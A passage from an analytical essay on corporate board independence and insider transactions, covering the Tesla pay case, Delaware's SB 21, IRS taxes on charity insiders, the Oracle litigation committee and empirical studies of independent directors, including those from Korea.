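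The defendants then had to prove that the plan was fair. They had a serious argument, since Musk would get nothing from it unless shareholders became much richer, and the shareholders did. McCormick, the judge, replied that the board had never asked whether Tesla needed to pay so much. With 21.9% of the shares, Musk already stood to gain almost $11 billion from each $50 billion rise in Tesla's value. She cancelled the whole plan.

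Tesla's board put the plan to shareholders again and sent them a copy of the court's opinion. Holders of a majority of the disinterested shares approved it in June 2024 (Katten, *Delaware Corporate Law at an Inflection Point*). McCormick refused to change the ruling because she thought the defence came too late and Tesla's new statement to shareholders was also misleading (Sherman and Neely, 2025, *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Recission of Musk’s 2018 Equity Award*).

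On 19 December 2025 the Delaware Supreme Court restored the plan. The justices had "varying views on the liability determination" (quoted in O'Connell 2025, *Current Month (December 2025)*) and agreed only that cancelling the plan was the wrong remedy. Cancellation is supposed to put both sides back where they started, but here it would have left Musk unpaid for six years of work. *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Court of Chancery's Rescission* (Bell, Kristy and Grasso) reports that Tornetta won $1 in nominal damages for Tesla. The justices also sharply cut the $345 million fee that McCormick had awarded to the shareholder's lawyers.

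Both sides of the wider argument can cite this case. A single shareholder brought to trial the largest pay award in history, which no independent director had tried to stop. But the dispute ended almost eight years after the grant, with Musk keeping the whole award. The appeal court also did not decide whether Musk controlled Tesla or whether the plan was fair, so later judges have little guidance on either point.

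SB 21 has since made a similar challenge harder. Someone who has neither a majority of the votes nor the right to choose most of the board now counts as a controlling shareholder only if they have at least a third of the votes and as much power over management as a majority owner would. A chief executive with 21.9% would not qualify unless allied with other shareholders. Approval by either disinterested directors or informed shareholders would be enough to protect the award, and directors who passed the stock exchange's independence test would be presumed disinterested. Tornetta's evidence about friendships and holidays might have overcome that presumption at trial, but a shareholder needs some of that evidence much earlier to avoid dismissal.

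### Taxes on insiders at charities

Charities have no owners who can sue over a bad deal, so Congress gave the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax authority, the power to penalise charity insiders with special taxes.

The strictest rule, section 4941 of the tax code, applies to private foundations, which usually get their money from one family or company. It bans almost all sales, leases, loans and other dealings between a foundation and its insiders, even on terms that favour the foundation. An insider may still give the foundation goods or an interest-free loan, and the foundation may pay a reasonable amount for personal services it needs, such as legal or investment advice. If the $1.2 million contract is for something more ordinary, such as cleaning, the ban covers it at any price.

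Section 4958 allows public charities to deal with insiders but taxes any "excess benefit", the value an insider receives beyond what they give in return. The excess benefit in the $1.2 million contract is $300,000, so the tax would be very different under the two sections.

| | Public charity (section 4958) | Private foundation (section 4941) |
|---|---|---|
| Amount on which the tax is based | $300,000 excess | $1.2 million, the whole price |
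| First tax on the insider | 25%, once: $75,000 | 10% for each year or part of a year: $120,000 a year |
| Further tax if the insider does not put things right in time | 200%: $600,000 | 200%: $2.4 million |
| Tax on managers who knowingly approve the deal | 10%, or $30,000, but capped at $20,000 in all | 5% a year, or $60,000, but capped at $20,000 in all |

A director of a public charity can correct the violation by repaying the $300,000 with interest, but still owes the first tax of $75,000 unless the IRS waives it because there was a good excuse. A director who refuses to repay owes $675,000 in tax. That money goes to the government, so the charity gets its $300,000 back only if the director repays it or someone sues.

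The first tax may be too low to deter a determined cheat. Suppose a director plans to repay the money if caught. The director gains $300,000 if undetected and loses $75,000 if detected. Leaving aside interest, legal costs and embarrassment, the director comes out ahead on average unless the chance of getting caught is above 80%. The cap on the tax managers owe is also low. If all eight of the director's colleagues knowingly approved the contract, they would owe $20,000 in total, or $2,500 each.

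The ban on foundations' insider deals has the opposite problem, since it penalises even deals that favour the foundation. If the director's firm charged a foundation only $800,000 for cleaning worth $900,000, the first tax would still be $90,000 for each year or part of a year until the two sides undid the deal.

Public charities can protect themselves by following a procedure in the Treasury's regulations. People without a conflict must approve the deal in advance, rely on data about what similar organisations pay for similar things, and promptly record their reasons. The IRS must then presume that the price is reasonable unless it has enough evidence to outweigh the data. This is weaker than Delaware's protection, since the presumption can fail if the price was too high. The charity also has to gather market data, which might well have turned up a supplier at $900,000.

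### State rules for charities

California and New Hampshire have rules on insider deals as well as mandates for charity boards. Besides a fair price and disinterested approval, section 5233 of California's Corporations Code requires the board to investigate and conclude that the charity could not have got better terms elsewhere with reasonable effort. If a director breaks the rule, a court can make that director hand over the profits.

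Board approval under section 5233 requires votes from a majority of all the directors in office, not counting the votes of directors with a stake in the deal. A nine-member board therefore needs five votes from directors with no stake. If five of the nine have a stake, the other four cannot approve the deal, but the charity can ask the state's attorney general or a court to approve it instead.

New Hampshire's rule has a much lower threshold. The General Court's *Regulation of Certain Transactions Involving Directors, Officers, and Trustees of Charitable Trusts* covers any director whose deals with a charity exceed $500 in a year. The deal must be in the ordinary course of business and at a fair price or a discount. Two-thirds of the disinterested directors must approve it after a full discussion, with the interested director out of the room except to answer questions. On a nine-member board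 with one interested director, approval takes six votes, one more than in Delaware or California. Even a unanimous board could not approve the $1.2 million contract, because the price is too high.

New Hampshire also relies heavily on publicity. A charity must keep a list of insider deals, show it to board members and donors who ask, and send it to the state each year. If a director's deals reach $5,000 in a year, the charity must notify the state and publish the director's name and the amount in a newspaper before going ahead with the deal. Loans to directors are illegal, and any director who agrees to one is personally liable until the borrower repays it. Most sales of land between a charity and its directors need a probate court's approval. A single board member can ask a court to declare an insider deal void, even if the rest of the board approved it.

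These demands are heavy for a small charity that wants to buy $6,000 of printing from a trustee at cost. But a charity that buys its printing elsewhere needs no vote or newspaper notice, and it can keep any board the state's other rules allow.

### Who approves when nobody is independent

Critics of this approach point out that most of these rules require approval by disinterested people, and a board without independent directors may not have any. If so, transaction-level rules work only where something like an independence mandate has already put such people on the board.

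This is partly true of listed companies. Delaware's presumption in favour of directors who pass the exchange's test depends on the exchanges having such a test. Even a controlled company can ask members of its independent audit committee to judge a deal with its owner.

Requiring a committee of two disinterested directors demands much less than requiring a board with an independent majority, and directors who are employees can serve on the committee if the insider has no power over their jobs. The weakness is that the rest of the board picks the committee. A chief executive's friends on the board could choose two more friends, and under SB 21 a shareholder might struggle to prove it.

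Some rules don't require directors' approval. The ban on private foundations' insider deals applies equally whoever is on the board. In Delaware, shareholders can approve a deal and a court can examine its fairness. California's attorney general can approve a charity's contract.

These options help with the hardest case, in which the chief executive owns the supplier and the other eight directors work for the chief executive. A company can ask its shareholders to approve the contract, or the chief executive can defend the price in court. In a public charity, approval by the eight employees does not create the federal presumption, because the regulations treat people who work under the insider as conflicted. The contract is still lawful if the price is fair, but the charity must defend the price without the presumption.

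In New Hampshire, a director who has had a deal with the charity in the same year cannot vote. Read literally, this rule covers salaried directors other than the executive director, so eight salaried employees could not approve anything. But the rule exempts arrangements that began before a person joined the board, so employees who became directors after they were hired could apparently vote on their boss's contract. The fair-price requirement would still apply, but someone would have to be willing to enforce it.

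Transaction-level rules can therefore work without an independent majority, but someone outside the insider's influence must still approve or challenge the deal. A listed company has shareholders with money at stake, and in the Tesla case a challenge from one of them was enough. A charity without members must rely on a director who is willing to take colleagues to court, or on an official who may never hear of the contract.

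## The case for matching independence to the conflict

Both remedies depend on finding people outside the insider's influence, but the insider is not always the same person. A director with no ties to the chief executive may be beholden to the founder. A third group of scholars would therefore assess directors' independence separately for each conflict, looking at a director's ties to the person who stands to gain and at whether that person can put the director on the board or remove them.

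### Outsiders and situations

Rodrigues (2008), in *The Fetishization of Independence*, finds two conceptions of independence in American law. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act and its accompanying reforms, an independent director is an outsider with no financial ties to the company and no close relatives among its managers. Delaware's judges instead considered whether a director was independent of the particular person whose interests were at stake in the conflict before them.

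Rodrigues thinks the outsider test misses an obvious problem with executive pay. The directors who set it may have no financial ties to the company but plenty to the chief executive. Suppose the chief executive has invested $2 million of personal savings in a director's restaurant business. The outsider test does not catch this tie, because the company has paid the director nothing and the director is not related to the chief executive. That director should not set the chief executive's pay, but it may do no harm for the same director to vote on the $1.2 million contract with another board member's firm.

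Rodrigues also argues that independent directors are useful only where there is a conflict. They work part time and see little of the company, so they have no natural advantage over an executive in deciding where to build a factory. A board made up mostly of outsiders brings less knowledge of the company to every decision in exchange for protection in the few that involve a conflict.

Somebody has to notice a conflict before anyone can choose directors who are independent of it, so the argument works best for conflicts over a specific transaction with a stated amount, such as a contract or a pay award.

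### The Oracle case

The best-known example of Delaware's approach concerns the software company Oracle. In January 2001 four of its directors sold shares, and one of them, the chief executive Larry Ellison, received more than $894 million. On 1 March Oracle announced that its earnings would fall short of its forecast, and its share price fell 21% in a day. Shareholders brought a derivative action accusing the four directors of trading on inside information.

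Oracle responded by forming a special litigation committee, a small group of directors who can investigate such a lawsuit and ask the court to end it. Its two members, Joseph Grundfest and Hector Garcia-Molina, had joined the board after the share sales, and Oracle paid them only for their work as directors. Both appeared "unquestionably independent" under the exchanges' standards, according to FindLaw's *Director Independence*. The committee's lawyers interviewed 70 witnesses, and its 1,110-page report concluded that Oracle should drop the case.

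Leo Strine, then a judge of the Court of Chancery, had to decide whether to accept that conclusion. His opinion, *In re Oracle Corp. Derivative Litigation* (Strine, 2003), recounts that both committee members were professors at Stanford University, as was Michael Boskin, one of the accused directors, who had once taught Grundfest. Another accused director, Donald Lucas, had given Stanford $4.1 million and chaired a family foundation that had given it $11.7 million more. Lucas had also donated $50,000 to the law school after Grundfest gave a speech at his request. Ellison had discussed funding a scholarship programme with a proposed budget of $170 million. The committee's report mentioned few of these ties, and most came out only when the shareholders' lawyers obtained documents and testimony.

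Strine accepted that nobody could take away the professors' jobs, because both had tenure. But he held that money and domination were not the only threats to independence. He imagined two brothers on a board, each rich from his own business and neither dependent on the other, and thought no sensible person would let one investigate the other. He wrote that "Homo sapiens is not merely homo economicus", since people also care about friendship, colleagues and their standing in the institutions they belong to.

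Strine let the lawsuit continue because the committee had to prove its own independence and had failed to. Someone in Grundfest's position would struggle to put these connections out of mind, and that was enough for Strine, who did not find that the professors had gone easy on anyone. Grundfest might even have been harder on his old teacher, to avoid looking partial. Ellison later settled the case by agreeing to pay $100 million to charity.

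The same two professors could have been good judges of a contract with a supplier that had nothing to do with Stanford. Strine also thought it easier to refuse a colleague a deal than to accuse one of serious wrongdoing, so a director might be independent enough to do the first but not the second. He called the exchanges' definitions of independence "blanket labels" that take no account of the decision at issue.

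Delaware has since moved towards those labels through SB 21, which relies on boards' findings of independence under exchange rules. The Council of Institutional Investors, which represents large shareholders, objected in a letter quoted in Barton's *Delaware law changes parameters for transactions* (2025). Boards generally base these findings on questionnaires that directors fill in themselves, so a board can miss a conflict that a director leaves out. The Oracle committee's report suggests that such omissions are a realistic worry, since it left out most of its members' relevant ties even though the committee was trying to prove its independence to a judge.

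### Who can appoint and remove a director

Even a court that carefully examines directors' friendships and donations may overlook the tie every director has to whoever controls their seat. Bebchuk and Hamdani (2017), in *Independent Directors and Controlling Shareholders*, argue that this tie undermines independent directors in companies with a controlling shareholder. Nobody joins such a board, or stays on it, without that shareholder's support. The shareholder doesn't need to threaten anyone, because a well-advised shareholder who wants to drop a difficult director can give some other reason at the next election.

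Outside investors have no comparable power to keep a director who protects them or remove one who does not. Bebchuk and Hamdani accept that integrity and professional pride also influence directors, but company law does not usually rely on those motives alone. Delaware's judges have given surprisingly little weight to the power to appoint directors. In a 2004 case about Martha Stewart's company, the state's Supreme Court held that Stewart's 94% of the votes was not enough to cast doubt on the directors' independence.

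Bebchuk and Hamdani propose making a few directors, whom they call "enhanced-independence" directors, answerable to outside investors. These investors could at least veto the directors' appointment, re-election and removal, and perhaps decide re-election and removal themselves. The directors would play the main part in approving deals with the controlling shareholder. They would have no special role in other business, so the controlling shareholder could still set the company's strategy.

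There are precedents. The American Stock Exchange once required a version of this arrangement for some companies with two classes of shares, and Britain, Italy and Israel have introduced others. (Both scholars helped to reform Israel's law, so they are not neutral observers of it.)

Bebchuk and Kastiel (2025), in *How to Control Controller Conflicts*, apply the idea to SB 21. The law does not trust directors to approve a buyout on their own, and Bebchuk and Kastiel see no reason to trust the same directors with a supply contract. Large investors notice a buyout, so directors who give in may damage their reputations, whereas fewer people will notice the $1.2 million contract. The owner may also be able to reward the directors. Bebchuk and Kastiel cite research by the law professor Da Lin, who found that controlling shareholders often give nominally independent directors senior jobs or board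 seats at their other companies.

They would keep the double approval from MFW for decisions on which shareholders must vote anyway, such as changes to the company's charter. For other deals, approval by directors whom the minority shareholders had accepted could be enough. This answers the strongest practical argument for SB 21, that a subsidiary cannot hold a shareholder vote every time it buys something from its parent. The shareholders would vote once on the directors, who could then decide on each contract.

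### Directors with one job

Pacces (2019), in *Procedural and Substantive Review of Related Party Transactions*, would give outside shareholders more power, but only over the company's deals with insiders. They, and not the controlling shareholder, would nominate, appoint and remove a minority of the directors. These directors would only approve or reject such deals, and they could demand any relevant information and hire experts at the company's expense.

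Suppose the supplier in the $1.2 million contract belongs to a shareholder with 60% of the votes and the shares. The other shareholders would bear $120,000 of the $300,000 loss. Two directors might be enough to approve the contract under Pacces's plan, as they are under SB 21, but under Pacces's plan those other shareholders would have chosen them.

Pacces would make these directors' approval final. A court could check whether outside shareholders had really chosen them and whether they had enough information, but it could not decide whether the price was fair, because judges see a deal only after it has gone wrong. An owner's firm might charge more than the market price because it has tailored the equipment it sells to the company's needs. If the product then fails, a judge may see only the high price. Directors assess the deal before anyone knows how it will turn out.

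Pacces limits the directors' job because of his view of British law, which lets shareholders remove any director at any time. This power is a strong check on insider deals, but activist hedge funds can also use it to force a change of strategy. Pacces (2011), in *Controlling the Corporate Controller's Misbehaviour*, had already argued that American lawsuits discourage good deals as well as bad ones, while British shareholders can influence much more than self-dealing. The independent directors he proposes are supposed to stop bad deals without taking over the company. Companies could opt out, but if the alternative was laxer, they would need the outside shareholders' consent.

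This is partly an independence mandate, because certain people must be on the board before any deal comes up, and partly a transaction-level rule, because they act only once there is a deal. It would add less in a company without a controlling shareholder, where outside shareholders already elect the whole board.

### What companies disclose about independence

Outside shareholders can use such powers well only if they know about directors' ties, and companies tell them very little. In *Out of Sight, Out of Mind*, Nili found that many listed companies explained their findings of independence by saying only that the board had found all its non-employee directors independent under the exchange's rules. Only a minority gave investors useful information, and some companies' disclosures had worsened over time. Nili found no effort by the exchanges or the SEC to check the boards' findings.

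One of his examples is Tim Cook, who was chief executive of Apple when Nike made him its lead independent director in June 2016. Just over two months later, Apple and Nike announced a jointly branded watch, which they called the latest result of a long partnership. The announcement did not mention Cook's role at Nike. Bob Iger, then chief executive of Disney, was similarly an independent director of Apple while the two companies did business together. Apple told shareholders that the dealings were on ordinary commercial terms and that Iger had no material interest in them.

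Neither company necessarily broke a rule. Apple's revenue that year was more than $200 billion, so under the NYSE's 2% limit Nike could have paid Apple over $4 billion without automatically disqualifying Cook. Cook may well have been an excellent judge of Nike's executive pay but a poor judge of its contracts with Apple. Investors could not tell whether Nike's board had considered this difference.

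Nili would require companies to disclose, for each independent director, all the information the board considered. He also suggests that someone outside the board verify its findings. Disclosure would cost much less than new elections and would be useful whichever remedy lawmakers prefer. But in a controlled company, shareholders who learned of a troubling friendship would still lack the votes to do anything about it.

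### When managers are not enriching themselves

*Independence Reconceived* (Hill and Nili, 2023) reports that around 85% of directors of American public companies now count as independent, yet scandals continue. Some involve ordinary self-dealing. At the broadcaster CBS, a special committee went along with a deal that favoured the controlling shareholder, and the defendants later settled a lawsuit over it for $167.5 million. Bebchuk and Hamdani would expect this kind of failure.

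Other scandals do not fit their explanation. To raise sales figures, staff at the bank Wells Fargo opened more than 1.5 million accounts and 500,000 credit cards without customers' consent. The board had received reports of internal complaints about sales practices since 2005, eleven years before the scandal broke. The Federal Reserve, which supervises large American banks, told the lead independent director, Stephen Sanger, that he did not appear to have pressed managers for information and action even after he knew how serious the problems were. Hill and Nili also cite Boeing, whose independent board went along with management's disregard of safety before the crashes of its 737 MAX aircraft.

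Hill and Nili call this problem managerial overzealousness. The managers may sincerely be pursuing the company's profit or market share, but they give too little thought to the risks. A director with no ties to them may admire their success and approve their plans without enough scrutiny. Hill and Nili therefore want directors who will question a plan even when nobody is enriching themselves. They suggest a duty to examine proposals critically, directors whom management has not nominated, more varied boards, and a "contrarian" director who would hold that role for a limited term.

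These ideas are plausible, but the evidence for them comes mainly from notorious failures. It does not show how often independent boards quietly prevented similar failures, or whether a contrarian would have changed the result at Boeing. The cases do show that a director's lack of ties is a poor guide to whether they will challenge management.

### Costs, factions and late rulings

Matching directors to conflicts has drawbacks. Large investors would have to find and elect suitable candidates, which they have traditionally been reluctant to do. Pacces points to Italy, where minority shareholders can nominate their own candidates and institutional investors take an active part. Directors whose only job is to review conflicts might also reject every deal to protect their reputations. His best evidence against this is from Chile, where insider deals need approval from directors not appointed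 by the controlling shareholder, and useful loans within business groups still go ahead.

A board may also split into factions if some of its members answer to different people. Suppose a company makes cars with engines that it can buy only from its owner's other business. Two directors who can refuse the engine contract can decide whether the company makes cars at all. Enriques put this objection to Pacces, who agrees that it is ultimately impossible to separate insider deals from the strategy behind them. Pacces replies that the directors would owe duties to all shareholders and would lack the information to promote a rival strategy. But the claim that they would lack information is hard to reconcile with his plan to give them unlimited access to company information. Keeping their number small stops them from outvoting the owner on other business, but they could still stop the company from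 making cars by refusing the engine contract.

The courts' approach has a different weakness, because directors may learn too late whether they count as independent. Oracle formed its committee in February 2002, and Strine ruled against it in June 2003, after the members had finished their investigation. Earlier cases would have given them little guidance. Strine admitted that Delaware's courts had been inconsistent. The courts had disqualified a brother-in-law and a grandson but accepted a cousin. In 2000, one judge ruled that a 15-year professional and personal relationship did not by itself cast doubt on a director's independence. In the Tesla case, a 15-year relationship was one of the facts that counted against the chair of the compensation committee.

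Under a 2025 Texas statute, which appears in Counsel Stack's *Determination of Independent and Disinterested Directors*, a company that forms a committee to consider deals with insiders can ask a court for an early hearing on whether the committee's members are independent and disinterested. According to the Texas Lawbook, the company must give public notice, and the ruling is binding unless new facts emerge. Every listed Texas company can use the procedure, and private ones can opt in.

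This deals with uncertainty better than SB 21's presumption does, because a judge looks at the particular directors. But the ruling depends on what the judge hears, and at an early hearing the company knows far more about its directors than any shareholder who might object. In Oracle, the most damaging facts emerged only after months of litigation. A similar committee in Texas could win a ruling on incomplete facts and lose its protection when the rest came out. That seems right if the committee hid something, but it means an early ruling gives directors certainty only if they have been thorough about their own connections.

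### Where the three views part

Supporters of mandates expect a director with no ties to management to act differently from one who has them. Bebchuk and Hamdani doubt that a lack of ties is enough when the insider decides who holds the seat. If boards that meet the formal tests approve fewer bad insider deals, even in controlled companies, there is less need for special elections.

Weak enforcement is a bigger problem for transaction-level rules. Where outsiders rarely sue or investigate, it matters more to have a board member who can refuse a transaction.

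The third view is harder than the others to apply to charities. The plans of Pacces and of Bebchuk and Hamdani rely on outside shareholders, who have money at stake and can vote. A charity without members has nobody in that position. Someone else would have to choose the directors who judge its insider deals, or the charity would have to rely on rules that don't require such directors.

The largest disagreement is over harm that does not come through transactions. A rule on contracts with insiders would not have stopped Wells Fargo's fake accounts. Velikonja's objection to mandates also applies to directors chosen by outside shareholders, because those directors would have little reason to prevent harm to others that makes the company richer. If directors are as loyal to whoever appoints them as Bebchuk and Hamdani think, protecting the public may require someone other than shareholders to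 choose some of the directors. The AI developer Anthropic has tried to arrange this through a trust.

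## Whether independent boards reduce insider dealing in companies

The ideal evidence on independence mandates would be a record of the bad insider deals that boards rejected, but nobody has one because rejected contracts seldom leave a trace in the accounts. Researchers instead study outcomes that should change if independent directors do their job. Some study performance, such as profits or the company's market value. Others study extraction, the money insiders take at other shareholders' expense, for example through excessive pay or overpriced contracts with their own businesses.

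Company performance is a poor measure of whether independent directors prevent extraction by insiders. If a company earns $500 million a year, the $300,000 overpayment costs it 0.06% of its profit, and no study of profits could detect a change that small. Independent directors could stop every such contract with no visible effect on average performance. A company may also do better under independent directors because they replaced a weak chief executive, even if they never questioned a contract.

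### Companies choose their own boards

Comparing companies that have many independent directors with companies that have few can mislead, because companies choose their directors. Bhagat and Black, in *The Non-Correlation between Board Independence and Long-Term Firm Performance*, found that American companies with low profits tend to add independent directors. Many of those companies would have kept struggling for a while whoever joined the board, so the comparison makes the new directors look worse than they are. It can also make independent directors look better than they are, because an owner who does not intend to cheat anyone loses little by appointing them, and they may then get credit for the owner's honesty.

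*The effect of board structure on firm value* (Black and Kim, 2012) argues that most research on boards lacks a sound basis for inferring cause and effect. A new law can provide one, because it changes boards that would otherwise have stayed the same. Suppose that after a law requires an independent majority, average pay for chief executives rises from $5 million to $6 million at companies that already had such a majority, and from $5 million to $5.2 million at companies that did not. A researcher who assumes that pay would otherwise have risen equally in both groups would conclude that the law held pay down by $0.8 million in the second group. Economists call this method difference-in-differences.

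The assumption may be wrong, since companies that had avoided independent directors probably differed in other ways too. It is more plausible if the law applies only to companies above a certain size, because those just over the threshold are likely to be similar to those just under it, except that only the larger ones must change their boards.

Companies can also comply without changing much. When the American mandates arrived, some directors went from being classified as non-independent to independent because of how the rules defined the term. *Were Non-Independent Boards Really Captured Before Sarbanes-Oxley?* (2017) treats companies that complied this way as a placebo group. The same people stayed on their boards, so new directors can't explain any change in the companies' results. Kay and Vojtech (2015), in *Corporate Governance Responses to Director Rule Changes*, raise the possibility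 that a company forced to add independent directors will relax some other control over its managers and end up with about as much control as before.

### Effects on performance

Bhagat and Black studied 934 of the largest American companies, using performance figures for 1985 to 1995, and found that those with more independent boards did no better than the rest. According to Clarke's summary of the results, independent directors with large shareholdings may have added value, and having some insiders on the board may have helped too. Clarke also cites work by April Klein, who found that audit, compensation and nominating committees had little if any effect on performance, regardless of who sat on them. The American mandates later required these three committees to be independent. Klein did find better performance at companies with insiders on their finance and investment committees.

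Because struggling companies add independent directors, comparisons like these may hide a real benefit. Duchin, Matsusaka and Ozbas (2010), in *When are outside directors effective?*, largely avoided this problem by using regulations that forced some companies to appoint more outside directors. Performance improved where outsiders could easily learn about the company, and worsened where information was hard to get. Averaging the two groups would hide both effects, which may be one reason other studies found no effect. In an earlier draft, Duchin and colleagues explain that well-informed outsiders can restrain managers, while poorly informed ones may steer a company into unprofitable projects.

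Checking a contract often takes less knowledge than running the business. Directors who could not judge a drug company's research plans could still check a catering contract by finding out what other firms charge. They would have more trouble pricing a half-finished laboratory project that only the controlling shareholder understands. The finding by Duchin and colleagues therefore lends some support to Rodrigues's view that independent directors are most useful when there is a conflict, although the study measured performance and not insider deals.

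### Chief executives' pay after 2002

Of the ways insiders might extract money from a company without a controlling shareholder, the chief executive's pay is the easiest to measure. In 2009, Vidhi Chhaochharia and Yaniv Grinstein published the most encouraging result for mandates. They compared companies that lacked an independent majority on their boards when the exchanges introduced their rules with companies that already had one. Pay fell by about 17% at the companies that had to change, relative to the others.

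Guthrie, Sokolowsky and Wan (2010), in *CEO Compensation and Board Structure Revisited*, reanalysed the same data on 865 companies over six years and traced most of the effect to two of them, neither of which appears to show a board restraining its chief executive's pay. At Apple, Steve Jobs's total pay fell from $600 million in 2000 to $1 a year in 2004 and 2005. The earlier sum included share options that turned out to be worthless, while the value of the Apple shares he held rose by $465 million between 2003 and 2005. At the watch company Fossil, Kosta Kartsotis, who with his brother owned about 30% of the company, chose to cut his own pay from $255,000 to almost nothing in 2005. The cut was small in dollars, but it weighed heavily in the results because the study measured proportional changes.

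Without Apple and Fossil, the estimated reduction in pay fell from about 17% to between 4% and 5% and was no longer statistically significant. A modest reduction remains possible, but these data give no good evidence of one.

Guthrie and colleagues also found that pay rose at companies whose compensation committees had not been fully independent before the rules. The increase was largest where big shareholders sat on the board or institutions held concentrated stakes. This is evidence against treating high pay as a sign of weak oversight, because those shareholders were well placed to object. Perhaps the boards wanted better managers, or had to pay more to managers whom they supervised more closely. The amount of pay is a poor measure of extraction unless researchers also know what the company got for it.

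Who appoints directors and what they own may matter more than whether they pass the formal test of independence. Clarke cites an Australian study by Robert and John Evans in which independent directors had no effect on chief executives' pay. Pay tended to be lower where the non-executive directors owned shares, and to rise along with the directors' own fees where they did not.

*Co-opted Boards* (2014), by Jeffrey Coles, Naveen Daniel and Lalitha Naveen, measured the share of directors who had joined after the chief executive took office. Where that share was higher, chief executives were less likely to lose their jobs for poor performance, and their pay was higher without a matching increase in its link to performance. The share of directors who were independent and had arrived before the chief executive predicted these outcomes better than the usual count of independent directors. Self-selection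 is still a concern, since a chief executive with strong bargaining power may be able to influence both appointments and pay. But the result fits Bebchuk and Hamdani's argument about controlling shareholders, because here too directors seem to be more lenient with the person who was in charge when they were appointed.

The case for a mandate in companies with dispersed ownership is therefore weak on this evidence, but the evidence is narrow. Most NYSE companies had an independent majority before the rules required one, so studies of the American reforms measure only what happened when the rest had to adopt one. We can't infer from them what would happen to a board on which everyone worked for the chief executive.

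### Dominant shareholders in 22 countries

The results are more favourable to independent directors where one shareholder has great power. Dahya, Dimitrov and McConnell (2008), in *Dominant shareholders, corporate boards, and corporate value*, studied 782 large industrial companies in 22 countries, mostly using 2002 data. Each company had a dominant shareholder, meaning that its largest shareholder held at least 10% of the votes. That threshold is much lower than the NYSE's for a controlled company, though the average dominant holding was above 50% in Brazil, India, Italy and Mexico.

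The test of independence covered ties to the dominant shareholder as well as to the company. Directors failed if, for example, they shared the shareholder's surname or worked for the company, for a business above it in the chain of ownership, or for any other firm in which the shareholder held at least 10%. About 53% of the 7,942 directors passed.

Dahya and colleagues compared companies using Tobin's Q, which is roughly a company's market value divided by the value of its assets in the accounts. Average Q was 1.32 where no more than a third of directors were independent and 1.57 where at least two-thirds were. After they adjusted for size, growth, industry and other differences, doubling the independent share of the board, say from 30% to 60%, was associated with an increase in Q of about 0.19 in countries with weak legal protection for shareholders. That is a substantial difference, since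 the average Q in those countries was 1.38. They found no statistically significant relationship in countries with strong protection, including the United States, Britain and Canada.

Dahya and colleagues also looked directly for insider deals in the financial reports they found for 754 of the companies. Of these companies, 148 disclosed at least one deal with the dominant shareholder or an affiliated business in 2002. After similar adjustments, the odds of such a deal were about 30% lower when the independent share of the board was twice as large. This result was barely statistically significant by the usual standard. Before adjustment, the difference was small. Boards averaged 49.4% independent at companies that reported deals and 53.2% at those that did not.

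It is unclear from the reports whether the terms of the deals were fair, so independent directors may have stopped overpriced contracts or, to avoid trouble, useful ones. Companies with insider deals had slightly lower market values relative to their assets (Tobin's Q), which suggests that investors disliked the deals on average.

Self-selection is a bigger problem. Companies that sold new shares between 2002 and 2004 had more independent boards than those that did not, at 56% against 50%. An owner who wants outsiders' money has good reason both to appoint independent directors and to give up questionable deals, so the directors need not have caused the change. Dahya and colleagues tried to correct for this in their analysis of Q, and the relationship held. But the correction assumes that a company's recent share returns affect its choice of directors and are not otherwise connected to its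 market value, which is hard to believe.

Independent directors' access to information can also depend on why the owner appointed them. Directors invited to reassure investors can insist on access before they join, but those appointed because the law requires it may find that the owner would prefer to tell them nothing.

### Korea's size threshold

The best evidence on requiring outside directors comes from Korea. After the East Asian financial crisis of 1997–98, it required listed companies to fill at least a quarter of their board seats with outside directors. In 1999 it adopted stricter rules for companies with assets above 2 trillion won, then about $2 billion. Outsiders had to hold at least half the board seats at these companies and at least two-thirds of the seats on a new audit committee, which an outsider had to chair. A separate committee had to nominate the outside directors. Few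 Korean companies had any outside directors before 1998, so the rules were a much bigger change for most of them than the American rules were for American companies.

Black and Kim studied how share prices reacted as the government revealed its plans between June and August 1999. The proposed threshold was then 1 trillion won, so they compared 54 companies that had assets of 1 trillion to 4 trillion won against 47 that had between half a trillion and 1 trillion. The larger companies' shares rose by about 15% relative to the others. When the government first named the threshold, on 25 August, 18 companies just above it gained 6.4% relative to the smaller ones within a few trading days.

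To check whether something else had favoured large companies that summer, Black and Kim looked at 428 companies in six other East Asian economies and found no similar gain for the larger ones. They also found no short-term change in large Korean companies' profits or growth that could explain the increase. Smaller Korean companies that adopted the main reforms voluntarily had similar gains.

The government later raised the threshold to 2 trillion won, which released 31 of the 54 companies in the main comparison from the rules. If investors had bid up those companies' shares because of the rules, the gains should have faded, but the overall gap between the larger and mid-sized companies showed no significant trend for the rest of 1999. A separate comparison at the final threshold fits that explanation better. Between the end of May and December 1999, Tobin's Q rose by about 14% more at companies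 above 2 trillion won than at mid-sized ones, and the advantage lasted until at least the end of 2004.

A company's share price may rise because investors expect the controlling family to take less, even if the company has not become more productive. Korea's chaebols, the family-controlled business groups that dominate its economy, fought the rules through their trade association, and Black and Kim infer from this that the families did not expect to gain. The minority shareholders' gain may therefore have come partly at the families' expense, which is what a rule against self-dealing should achieve.

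Black, Jang and colleagues (2015), in *Why Does Corporate Governance Affect Firm Value*, tested whether independent boards reduce insider dealing by comparing how much different chaebol companies gained in value. Suppose a family owns 20% of one company and 60% of its supplier. If the company overpays the supplier by $300,000, the family loses $60,000 through the company but gains $180,000 through the supplier, for a net gain of $120,000. Large companies whose controlling families had this kind of incentive gained about 30% during the reform period, compared with only 5% to 10% for large companies whose families did not. Investors apparently expected the new boards to limit self-dealing.

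The companies did not do fewer deals with their affiliates afterwards. But Black, Jang and colleagues found that these deals did less damage to the market value of better-governed companies, which suggests that those companies got fairer prices. That would be a better outcome than a fall in the number of deals, since deals within a business group can be efficient. However, the researchers inferred the prices rather than observing them. Their measure of governance covered disclosure and shareholders' rights as well as the board, so the result can't be attributed to outside directors alone.

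Black, Kim and Nasev (2021), in *The Effect of Board Structure on Firm Disclosure and Behavior*, re-examined the Korean reform with several methods and again found an increase in Tobin's Q. They also found better disclosure and some evidence of slower sales growth, but no convincing evidence of other changes. They warn that some common methods, including simple difference-in-differences, can produce false positives. The finding that value increased is fairly secure, but it is less certain, though plausible, that the increase came from boards obtaining fairer prices. The effect of outside directors on share prices also cannot be separated from that of the audit committees introduced with them.

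### Deals that never reach the directors

Share prices reflect what investors expect of a board rather than what its members do. Lin (2010), in *Weak Independent Directors, Strong Controlling Shareholders*, used interviews and company documents to study whether independent directors in Taiwan restrained controlling shareholders. Insider deals were common, but boards rarely monitored them. Most deals that did reach a board were sent there because the law specifically required it.

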